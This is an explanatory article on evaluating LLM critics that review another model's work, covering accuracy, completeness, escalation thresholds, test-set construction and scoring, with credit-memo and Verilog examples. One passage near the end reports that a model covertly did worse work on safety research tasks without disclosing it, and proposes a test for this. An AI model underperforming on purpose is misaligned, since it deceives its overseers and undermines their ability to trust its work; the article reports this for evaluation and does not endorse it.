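# Evaluating LLM critiques of another model's reasoning: accuracy, completeness and unjustified escalation

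## The analyst, the critic and the decision to escalate

Large language models (LLMs) draft credit memos, research reports and computer code, and a second model often reads the draft before anyone acts on it. The model that writes the draft is the analyst, and the model that reviews the analyst's output and reasoning and reports what is wrong is the critic. A third model, the judge, often grades the critic's work, because having people grade thousands of critiques is slow and expensive. After the critic reports, the case either ends or is escalated to a person or a stronger model. A bank or software firm that relies on this arrangement needs to know whether the critic's complaints are true, whether it found the faults that mattered, and whether the escalated cases were worth escalating.

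The practice grew out of two lines of research. In the first, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and people who had those critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model that points out ChatGPT's mistakes to the people who rate its answers. By October 2025, a later automated reviewer from OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The second line of research replaced human raters with models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this approach,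 and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Such judges are now the default for grading open-ended output, according to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

### A credit assessment with two errors

Suppose a bank's analyst reads a ferry company's accounts and writes a memo that recommends approving a loan to the company. The memo gives revenue growth as 10.9%, although revenue rose 5.7%, from €70 million to €74 million. It also leaves out the company's €15 million guarantee on a sister firm's debt, a liability that appears only in a note near the back of the accounts.

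The critic reads the memo and the accounts and judges the memo "flawed", with a stated confidence of 95%. It catches the memo's growth-rate error but misses the guarantee. It also claims that the interest cover (operating profit divided by interest) is 2.4, not 3.2 as the memo states, which would put it below the bank's minimum of 2.5. The memo's figure is correct, since operating profit was €9.6 million and interest was €3.0 million. The critic mistakenly added €1.0 million of loan repayments to the interest.

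The company is imaginary, but errors like these are common. The two growth figures come from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to illustrate a report whose text contradicts its own table. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) describes a platform on which LLMs already draft sections of credit memos for staff to edit. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), Luo, Gong and colleagues had four LLM agents write 1,440 investment memos from company filings, then checked 77,272 claims against those filings. The filings contradicted fewer than 2% of each agent's claims, yet 37% to 41% of the memos held at least one contradicted claim. Of the 1,063 contradicted claims, 155 were wrong growth calculations. Memos by one agent, OpenAI's Codex, averaged three contradicted claims if they had any, so a critic that stops at the first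 error can miss others.

A finding is a distinct fault that a critique alleges, and the reference errors are the faults known to be in the memo. One of the critic's two findings was real, so its accuracy (also called precision) is 50%. The other finding, the complaint about interest cover, is a false alarm. The critic found one of the memo's two reference errors, so its completeness (or recall) is also 50%. The error it didn't find, which concerns the guarantee, is a missed error.

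A model can have a low false-alarm rate even when most of its flags are wrong. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, had four models check 300 synthetic credit memos against six written requirements, with the right answer known for each. When Qwen3.5 27B checked all six in one call, it caught 79% of the defects and raised a false alarm on 4.7% of the checks where nothing was wrong. Defects were present in 37% of Liu's checks, so about nine in ten of the model's flags were real. Liu notes that defects are far rarer in practice. If they appeared in 2% of checks and the model's two rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of its flags would be real.

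Models seem especially prone to the kind of miss the critic made. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of LLM judge on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single planted fault, and counted how often the faulty note scored lower. Guessing would give 0.5. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text to point at. The size of the gap may differ for credit memos. But Liu's test contains no omissions, so although Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 99% of the defects there with no false alarms, that result is not evidence that it would notice a missing guarantee.

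Severity is how much a fault matters to the decision that rests on the work. The wrong growth rate makes the borrower look stronger, but the borrower may well qualify anyway, while the guarantee could be enough to reject the loan. Models do not grade severity consistently without a written rubric. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details, Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric and a different pair of models, it was 0.66.

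The stated confidence of 95% applies only to the verdict "flawed", not to either finding. A critic can be sure that a memo is flawed but unsure why, so a system that acts on individual findings needs a separate confidence for each. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that level. Measuring it requires many verdicts, so the ferry memo alone is not enough.

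### What the verdict conceals

The memo is flawed, so the critic's verdict is correct. A test that scores only verdicts would give full marks to this critique and to every critique below.

| Findings in the critique | Verdict | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, interest cover | Flawed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Interest cover only | Flawed | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Growth rate only | Flawed | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
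| Guarantee only | Flawed | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Growth rate, guarantee | Flawed | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A critique that complains only about interest cover reaches the right verdict, but its complaint is false. Accuracy and completeness scores also don't reflect how serious each error is. A critique that reports only the growth rate scores the same as one that reports only the guarantee, though only the second would alert the bank to a €15 million liability. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) similarly ask whether a critique with one serious, real bug and one false claim is better than a critique with two quibbles.

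*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared AI reviews of 48 machine-learning papers, half of them accepted, with the concerns that human reviewers had raised. One system found 44% of the human reviewers' concerns on the rejected papers, tying for the best recall among the systems running on the same model, but its verdict on the accepted papers was right less than 3% of the time. The system gives no explicit verdict, so Jin inferred one from its text, and the exact figure depends on how the verdict is inferred. Still, a critic that rejects nearly everything will be right about half the time on a balanced test set, whatever its reasons. In related work years earlier, Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' ability to critique answers catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad, which suggests that a model may detect a flaw it cannot put into words.

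Bad reasons also do damage after the verdict, because somebody acts on them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill (2026)* describes a critic that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem with a confident but mistaken argument. The model under review complied and changed its answer to 7. If the ferry memo goes back to the analyst with the critique attached, the analyst may well correct the growth rate but replace a correct interest cover with a wrong one and omit the guarantee again, so the revised memo would have as many errors as the original.

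### Two reasons to send a case up

A critic's doubt about its own verdict can be a reason to escalate. Suppose the critic had called the ferry memo "sound" with a confidence of 60%. The bank could accept that verdict and risk a bad loan, or pay a credit officer to check the memo. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), which includes loan approval among its test tasks, treats the choice as a comparison between the expected cost of a wrong decision and the cost of human review. Li and colleagues built a system on the same principle. An inexpensive judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to GPT-6, a stronger and much more expensive model. The judge passed 31% of 1,610 comparisons to GPT-6, and the combined system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

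A case can also be escalated because the critic is confident that it has found a serious problem. Suppose it is 90% confident that the ferry company breaches the bank's minimum interest cover, which is serious enough that a credit officer should see it before anything else happens. Trębacz and colleagues state that the probability that such a finding is correct, times the cost it would save, should exceed the cost of checking it plus the probability that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm.

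Greater confidence therefore makes a critic less likely to escalate from doubt and more likely to escalate from alarm. An overconfident critic escalates too seldom from doubt, because it settles verdicts it should have escalated, and too often from alarm, because it presents shaky findings as certain. Raising or lowering a single threshold cannot correct both errors.

An escalation is unjustified when the evidence available at the time and the costs involved do not warrant it. Escalation from doubt is unjustified when the critic's record shows that it is far more reliable than it states, or when a mistake would cost less than the review. If verdicts given with 60% confidence have turned out right 98% of the time, the 60% is a poor reason to call in a credit officer. Escalation from alarm is unjustified when the evidence does not support the finding or its severity. The evidence did not support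 the interest-cover complaint, since the accounts list interest and loan repayments on separate lines and a check of the critic's sum would have exposed the mistake. If the critic had escalated the growth rate as grounds for refusing the loan, the finding would have been true, but the escalation would still have been unjustified because it overstated the severity. Jin found that this kind of overstatement was common. Most of the systems marked 25% to 55% of their concerns on accepted papers as decisive, while the officials who accepted those papers had treated none of the human reviewers' concerns as decisive.

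### Needless is not the same as unjustified

An escalation is needless if the review changes nothing, but people know this only afterwards. For example, a critic might be 70% confident in its verdict on each of 100 cases and be right in 70 of them. If a wrong decision costs as much as four reviews, accepting all 100 verdicts without review produces 30 errors, which cost as much as 120 reviews. Escalating all 100 costs 100 reviews, assuming the reviewer catches every error. Escalation is therefore the better policy (the break-even confidence at these costs is 75%), even though 70 of the 100 escalations will be needless. Counting those 70 as mistakes would push the bank towards the more expensive policy.

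People tend to count decisions that turn out badly as mistakes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, supports the effect.

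The bias can also make a bad escalation look good. Suppose the critic's false complaint about interest cover sends the ferry memo to a credit officer, who finds the guarantee while checking the accounts, and the bank avoids a bad loan. The escalation was useful but still unjustified. If the bank rewarded the critic for it, the bank would get more false complaints, and only a few of them would happen to uncover a real problem.

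Baron and Hershey still allow outcomes two proper uses as evidence. An outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew when nobody recorded it, and a run of outcomes can correct the probabilities that people use in later decisions of the same kind. One needless escalation at a stated confidence of 90% means very little. If 60 out of 100 such escalations are needless, the stated confidence is too high, and a bank can no longer justify relying on it. To distinguish bad luck from miscalibration, an auditor needs a record of what information the critic had, what confidence it stated, and which costs and threshold applied at the time.

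### The order of the work

To measure accuracy and completeness, evaluators first need a test set of reasoning with known errors. They score the critic's findings against those errors and check whether its reasons support its verdict. An LLM judge usually does much of this grading, so evaluators need to measure the judge's own errors before relying on its scores. They can compare the critic's stated confidence with how often it is right only once the labels are trustworthy. Next, they weigh the consequences of errors against the burden of review to set a confidence threshold for escalation, and check that the threshold holds on cases they didn't use to choose it. Finally, they audit live escalations along with a sample of the cases the critic settled by itself, because the critic may not escalate a case if it fails to notice that a guarantee is missing.

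## Building a test set of reasoning with known errors

Each item in a test set for critics contains the material the critic will read, a label of "sound" or "flawed" for the reasoning and, if it is flawed, a list of the reference errors. The ferry memo and its accounts, with the label "flawed" and a list of the memo's two errors, would make one item. To build a few hundred items, an evaluator needs flawed reasoning, sound reasoning to compare it with, a rule for what to mark, and a way to catch wrong labels.

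### Sound items and matched pairs

A critic that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test set containing only flawed items, so the set needs sound items too. These controls work best when each is paired with a flawed answer to the same task. If all the flawed memos were about shipping companies and all the sound ones about bakeries, a critic could score well by rejecting anything about ships. Pairing the ferry memo with a corrected version prevents this.

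Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, built a test of this kind from 114 pairs of hardware modules, which are short pieces of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The two modules in a pair have the same specification, but only one of them meets it. The critic sees the specification and one module, never both. It answers "correct" or "buggy", or abstains, and adds a confidence and a short reason. It cannot run the code. Mahmud gave all 228 modules to 12 models, including these six:

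| Model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Both modules in a pair judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the false rejection rate (the share of correct modules that a model called buggy) ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the 12 models falsely rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. On the buggy modules alone, GPT-4.1 would rank above Claude Haiku 5.5, because it caught 112 of the 114 bugs and Haiku caught 110. But GPT-4.1 rejected 67 correct modules, while Haiku rejected two.

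Mahmud read the false rejections and found that models often misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements, or objected to constructs that the language allows. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 98% confident that a multiplier would cut off an intermediate result at four bits, although Verilog extends it to eight. The critic of the ferry memo made a similar mistake when it counted loan repayments as interest.

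Most models do better if they see both modules side by side and pick the correct one. This comparison is a poor substitute for judging one module at a time, because a bank reviewing a memo has no correct copy to compare it with. It also introduces an order bias in weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of the 114 pairs when Mahmud swapped the order of the modules.

The number of pairs limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 bugs, but the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate extends to 3.2%. It would have to catch every bug in a set of about 370 to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

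### Asking for the reason before the verdict

The five models with the highest false-rejection rates all gave short answers, typically about 100 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one). Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so the verdict could not draw on the reasoning written after it. In 15 answers, the model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite one. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct, worked out that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR, and concluded that it was buggy.

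Mahmud then moved the reason in front of the verdict and told the models to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before deciding. The accuracy of three short-answer models rose by 11 to 16 percentage points. To separate the effects of the two changes, Mahmud also tried each one alone on those three models. Their average accuracy was:

| | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
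| Verdict first | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Reason first | 81.4% | 86.7% |

The instruction to trace made answers about three times as long, but it helped only when the tracing came before the verdict. It made little difference for models that already reasoned at length.

With reason-first prompting, two of the three models made fewer false rejections but missed more bugs. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, while its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini's missed bugs rose from 3 to 16. Gemma 4 missed four bugs either way. The prompting therefore made some models more likely to accept code in general, including bad code, which a bank might not want if it worries more about missed liabilities than wasted checks. Because the format of the answer can change both error rates so much, evaluators should test a critic with the exact prompt they plan to use.

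Mahmud sampled five answers per module from each of three models, with some randomness, and took each model's majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. Majority voting cancels out random slips, but 93% to 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts, so most of the errors were systematic. A model that misunderstands a rule of Verilog will usually repeat the mistake in every sample. Combining three models from different companies worked better, but only matched the best single model's accuracy of 97.4%.

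### Natural errors and planted ones

Natural errors are mistakes that an analyst made while working. Planted errors are mistakes that an evaluator inserts into sound reasoning. Planting errors takes little effort, and the evaluator knows exactly what is wrong and where, but the errors may stand out.

RTLReviewBench allows a direct comparison of real and synthetic bugs. Of its 114 bugs, 97 are real mistakes by code-writing models, and engineers planted the other 17 by hand. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a synthetic bug, which software had made by changing a single operator or value in the correct module. Across 12 models, this gave 504 chances to miss each kind of bug. The models missed real bugs 28 times and synthetic bugs 9 times. Mahmud suggests that this is because a swapped operator is one visibly odd symbol, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The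 false-rejection rate hardly differed (22% and 21%), as expected, since the correct modules were the same. A test that used only the synthetic bugs would have understated the miss rate for real bugs by about two-thirds.

Natural errors can mislead too, because a test set can include only the ones that were noticed. Simulation found the errors in the hardware modules, but no simulator exists for credit memos. If a bank collects memos that its credit officers corrected, it will miss errors that everyone overlooked, such as a guarantee left out of a memo. The bank can add errors of this kind by deleting the sentence that discloses a guarantee from memos that have one, then reporting the results for natural and planted errors separately.

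Planted errors do not have to be crude. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used LLMs to insert errors that undermine a research paper's central claims. They started from 623 machine-learning papers that had passed peer review, which makes unplanned errors less likely, and followed these steps:

1. A model lists the paper's main claims that evidence could refute.
2. For each claim, the model rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds, and explains the error.
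3. A fresh copy of the model discards edits that announce themselves as errors, merely restate a limitation of the paper, or seem too easy to spot.
4. Another fresh copy searches the altered paper for the error. If it finds the error, the error is discarded as too easy.

GPT-5 generated 9,154 errors, of which 468 (5%) passed every filter and left a paper that still compiled. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 4,025, of which 1,287 (32%) did. Xi and colleagues kept one error per paper from each model's set, which gave 713 altered papers. In a manual check, 57 of 59 GPT-5 errors and 53 of 59 Gemini errors were valid. The invalid ones only restated an assumption, simplification or known limitation.

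GPT-5 did best of the five 2025 models that Xi and colleagues tested. It located 39.1% of the errors when it could point to ten passages, and 9.0% when only its first choice counted. These scores are low partly because the fourth step removes every error that the inserting model could find. This filter makes critics look too bad, whereas Mahmud's synthetic bugs made them look too good. A bank can use a filtered set to rank critics, but not to estimate how many errors a critic will miss in ordinary memos. Even for ranking, a critic should not be tested on errors it planted, so Xi and colleagues left such pairings out of their ranking. FLAWS also has no unaltered papers among its test items, so it provides no false-alarm rate.

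### False alarms on clean papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both detection and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers. The errors were of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues, such as an abstract that contradicts the results) and three levels of severity. Each paper had one unaltered copy and three altered copies with four errors each, which together covered every combination of type and severity once. They split the errors across three copies because few real papers contain as many as 12.

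The choice of model made a large difference. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A long, detailed prompt raised Gemini's score to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. The highest scores were 70.6% on astrophysics, from Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, and 81.1% on machine learning, from GPT-5.5 with the long prompt.

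Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. Skepthical, which downloads and reads the cited papers, found 47% of them, and no other reviewer found more than 27%. Claude Code, one of the other reviewers, had access to the same archive of papers but never retrieved any. Giving a critic access to accounts may not be enough, so a bank should also check that the critic reads them.

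Clean copies, in which nobody planted an error, make it possible to count false alarms. But real papers contain real mistakes, so a complaint about a clean copy may be correct. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore checked the complaints. One model picked out each reviewer's definite complaints and sorted them by type. Python code then checked the numerical ones, algebra software checked the mathematical ones, and panels of models from different companies judged the rest using the paper or the cited sources. Each complaint was classified as confirmed, false or ambiguous, and the false-alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's complaints that were false.

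Two small reviewers that their makers had trained for the job found fewer than 3% of the planted errors and had the highest false-alarm rates. The other nine all had false-alarm rates below 9% on astrophysics. On machine learning, six of the nine had rates below 10%, and the highest rate among the nine was 22.7%.

Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical complaints were false on astrophysics and 67% on machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test why, but their results suggest two likely reasons. First, models seem to report nonexistent mathematical errors when told to look for them. With the one-sentence prompt, single models raised almost no complaints about mathematics. A 471-word prompt that named the four types of error improved detection but raised the false-alarm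 rate on astrophysics from 1–9% to 17–27%, and most of the extra false alarms were mathematical. Second, false complaints about mathematics may be easier to identify. Algebra software can refute a claim that an equation has the wrong sign, whereas a panel will rarely call a vague complaint about the discussion section clearly false. The panel's members often disagreed about general complaints, with correlations between their votes of only 0.32 to 0.58.

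This false-alarm rate also depends on how many correct complaints a reviewer makes, so it is not comparable with Mahmud's false-rejection rate, which is a share of sound items. Switching GPT-5.5 to the long prompt on machine learning reduced its false complaints from 12 to 9, but its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13%. Also reporting false alarms per clean paper, which fell from 0.8 to 0.6 here, avoids the confusion.

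For astrophysics, planting the errors cost less than $1 in model fees, while running the reviewers and grading their output cost about $520.

### What to mark in a flawed item

A model can correctly judge an item flawed while citing an error that isn't there, so each flawed item needs its errors marked as well as its label. Mahmud examined the explanations in all 1,309 cases where a model had correctly called a module buggy. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the specification, both modules and the output of the failed simulation, but not the name of the model that wrote the explanation. They decided whether the explanation named the real defect, alleged one that didn't exist, or was too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the judges marked as false.

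Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest critic, called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but blamed a legal construct and never mentioned the reset. The person who checked the false explanations agreed with the judges on 48 of 50. Even so, both judges favoured explanations by models from their own company, by up to 9 percentage points. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for the same favouritism when judges decided whether a review had caught a planted error, and found none, possibly because comparing a review with a written list of errors leaves less room for subjective judgement.

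An evaluator must decide whether to mark every error in a piece of reasoning or only the first. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sound and flawed solutions checked by experts, does both. Its mathematics and science questions test whether a critic can find the first error. Marking only the first error suits a derivation, where one wrong step can invalidate every later step and there is little point in debating which later steps are separate errors. For law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, experts judged every sentence. For mathematics, AdvancedMathBench annotates the full chain of reasoning.

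The evaluator should mark every error in a credit memo. The missing guarantee is unrelated to the wrong growth rate, and marking only the growth rate would leave out the more serious error. The evaluator should also mark passages that an error affects indirectly. If the memo's summary mentions the company's "strong growth", a critic that objects to that phrase has found the growth-rate error in another place. Xi and colleagues had a model search for such passages after each edit, and gave credit for finding any of them.

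A test set would be better with separate labels for how visible an error is and how much it matters. Zubeldia and colleagues mixed the two in one severity scale of subtle, clear and blatant, where a typo or repeated word counted as a subtle general issue. In astrophysics, reviewers found 54% of the subtle general issues, 41% of the clear ones and 69% of the blatant ones. They found a larger share of the subtle issues than of the clear ones because a typo is easier to spot than a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results.

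### Auditing the labels

Mahmud accepted a pair only if the correct module passed its simulation and the buggy one failed. This rule mislabelled six of the first 120 pairs. In three of them, the supposedly buggy module contained the right logic with a small time delay, so its output reached the simulator late. In the other three, the modules differed only in how the simulator treated the first instant. Across the 12 models, these six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. They raised Claude Haiku 5.5's miss rate from 3.5% to 8.3%. They also made most models seem especially likely to miss bugs from one code generator, a pattern that disappeared once Mahmud removed the pairs.

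A faulty module can also be labeled "correct". All 12 models rejected one such module because its specification included a table that disagreed with it on one entry, which the simulation had missed. Mahmud left this pair in the main set, so it accounts for one of Claude Haiku 5.5's two false rejections. When the best critics make only a few errors, one bad label can account for a large share of their counted errors.

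A good audit of the labels starts with items on which many critics disagree with the label, and also reviews a random sample of the remaining items. If the evaluator reviews only disagreements, every correction will favour the critics, and wrong labels that the critics agree with will remain. Mahmud looked for suspect pairs partly by finding those in which the two modules' outputs barely differed, a criterion that doesn't depend on the critics' answers. Mahmud reported results both with and without the six pairs.

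Expert labels also need auditing. Recchia and colleagues had experts check whether each item's question was unambiguous and ready to use. All 190 items in one mathematics set passed, but only 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 Lojban items did. When a panel of models does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions. In the peer-review audit, one of the researchers judged whether a review had caught a planted error in 132 of the cases the panel had graded, without knowing its answers, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a catch that the researcher rejected, so the detection rates may be slightly too high. The check covered only one paper and did not include false alarms, on which the panel's members agreed much less.

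### Hints, familiar material and effort

A critic can score well without reviewing the reasoning if the item contains a hint about the answer. Mahmud removed file names and revealing comments, and discarded eight source items whose specification or code contained a hint. In a set of credit memos, the hint might be a file name that ends in "corrected" or a revision date that only the sound memos have. An evaluator can check for such hints by giving a model the memos without the accounts. If only the accounts could expose the errors, but the model still tells sound memos from flawed ones well above chance, the memos contain a hint.

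Models may also have seen the material before. Most of the correct modules in RTLReviewBench come from a public coding benchmark that could be in the models' training data. Models scored higher on these than on newer modules, although the newer ones are also longer. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model in their audit. Even so, with the long prompt and no access to the cited papers, single models caught 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. About a quarter of that gap arose because more of the machine-learning errors could be caught with general knowledge. The rest probably reflects the models' greater familiarity with machine-learning research. A critic's score on one subject is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

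The instructions affect what a critic reports. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted logical error each. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and in some of the others it had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. The systems were asked to write a review with strengths, weaknesses and a score, not to list every error. A test based on general reviews may therefore understate what a critic would find if asked to list errors.

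Some models may also try less hard on certain kinds of work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. An evaluator can test for this by giving a critic the same items under different descriptions, such as routine credit review and AI safety research, and comparing the scores.

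## Scoring a critique for accuracy and completeness

With a list of reference errors in hand, an evaluator can turn a critique into scores in six steps:

1. Split the critique into findings.
2. Merge findings that describe the same fault.
3. Match the findings to the reference errors.
4. Check whether the unmatched findings are real faults.
5. Calculate precision (accuracy) and recall (completeness).
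6. Take severity into account.

### From verdicts to findings

Early benchmarks skipped most of these steps and scored only verdicts. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, showed 17 models about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other kinds of reasoning, and asked whether each answer was correct. Precision was the share of rejected answers that were really wrong, and recall was the share of wrong answers that the model rejected. They combined the two into an F1 score:

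F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. GPT-4 scored 86.0 when the prompt included examples, and random guessing would score 50.8.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Since 51.6% of the answers were wrong, a critic that rejected every answer would have a precision of 51.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 68.1. Of the 15 general-purpose models that saw examples, only GPT-4 scored higher. F1 also doesn't count the sound answers a critic correctly accepts, a problem that RTLReviewBench avoids by reporting missed bugs and false rejections separately.

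*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores a critique's content instead of its verdict. Its method, MetaCritique, splits a critique into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Precision is the share of the critique's units that are true. Recall is the share of units in a reference critique that the critique also covers. GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques and did the grading. MetaCritique's F1 scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with scores based on human labels, whereas asking GPT-4 for a single mark from 1 to 7 gave correlations of only 0.39 to 0.51.

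Human critiques had a precision of 83.2% and a recall of 60.7%. AUTO-J, a model trained to write critiques, had a precision of 76.4% and a recall of 70.7%. People wrote 3.3 units per critique, compared with 8.1 for models, which probably explains some of their lower recall. GPT-4's reference critiques may also resemble other models' critiques more than they resemble people's.

An atomic unit is usually smaller than a finding, so a false alarm can consist mostly of true units. The ferry critic's complaint about interest cover contains four units: operating profit was €9.6 million, interest was €3.0 million, loan repayments were €1.0 million, and interest cover was therefore 2.4. The first three are true, so the complaint has a unit precision of 75%, although the fault it alleges doesn't exist. To measure whether a critic's complaints are true, an evaluator should count each alleged fault once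 and mark it real only if it exists.

### Merging and matching

A critic may report one fault several times. The ferry critic might object to the growth rate in a table, object again to "strong growth" in the summary, and then make its false complaint about interest cover. Two of its three complaints would be true, so its precision would appear to be 67%. Merging the two complaints about growth brings it back to 50%.

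Evaluators need a rule for when two complaints describe the same fault. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 software projects for bugs and compared their reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They counted a report and a bug as a match if fixing the root cause of either would also fix the other. The same rule works for memos. Correcting the ferry company's growth rate would also fix the claim of "strong growth", so complaints about the two describe the same fault. It would not disclose the guarantee, so that omission is a separate fault.

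Comparing every report with every bug would take a model a long time, so Paina and colleagues first used software to discard report-bug pairs with little in common in their location, wording or code. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged the remaining pairs. In a test on 17,177 pairs, including 67 matches confirmed by experts, the software kept 2.7% of the pairs and all 67 matches. In each of five runs, Gemini identified 65 or 66 of the matches and added at most one false match. Matching cost $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings.

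Bug reports come with line numbers, which makes them easier to match to errors than complaints about a memo. A complaint such as "the financial analysis needs more rigour" could describe almost any error, so an evaluator should not count a finding as a match unless it identifies the fault.

### Findings that match nothing

An unmatched finding may be false, or it may be a real error that nobody put on the list. In PROBE, at most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a listed bug. Paina and colleagues then gave a panel of models a sample of 100 findings from each of nine agents and told the panel to demonstrate each bug by running the code. The panel confirmed that 84% of the unmatched findings it could settle were real bugs. One person graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's answers and agreed with it on 93% of the 131 that both could settle.

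Many of these bugs were missing from the list because the maintainers hadn't fixed them. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect agent, reporting exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would have a precision of only 26% to 47% when scored against the list. *Active-SWE* (2026) found a similar gap for three agents. Experts found that only 10% to 48% of each agent's valid bugs were already on record.

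Human reviewers also overlook errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked contractors to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractors said CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%.

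Unmatched findings need more than a true-or-false label. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations that a scientific paper fails to mention. Its developers classified 100 of the system's unmatched findings by hand:

| Type of finding | Share | What an evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| A more specific version of a listed limitation | 40% | Count it as a match |
| Plausible but not on the list | 27% | Check it and, if real, add it to the list |
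| Already stated in the paper | 20% | Reject it as a finding, since the paper discloses it |
| Incorrect | 13% | Count it as a false alarm |

The developers were grading their own system, so they may have been generous. An evaluator can reduce this risk by hiding which critic produced each finding. The listed errors also need checking. When Paina and colleagues examined 100 bugs on their own list, they rejected 12.

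### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains 100 reference errors, and a critic makes 120 findings after merging. Of these, 72 match reference errors, 18 are real errors missing from the list, and 30 are false. Checking the unmatched findings changes the scores as follows:

| | Original list | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Findings counted as real | 72 | 90 |
| Known errors | 100 | 118 |
| Precision | 72/120 = 60% | 90/120 = 75% |
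| Recall | 72/100 = 72% | 90/118 = 76% |
| F1 | 65% | 76% |

The higher precision corrects the earlier score, because the 18 findings were never false alarms. The higher recall still overstates the critic's performance. The critic found all 18 of the errors added to the list, so its recall on them is 100% by construction, while errors that both it and the list's compilers missed remain uncounted.

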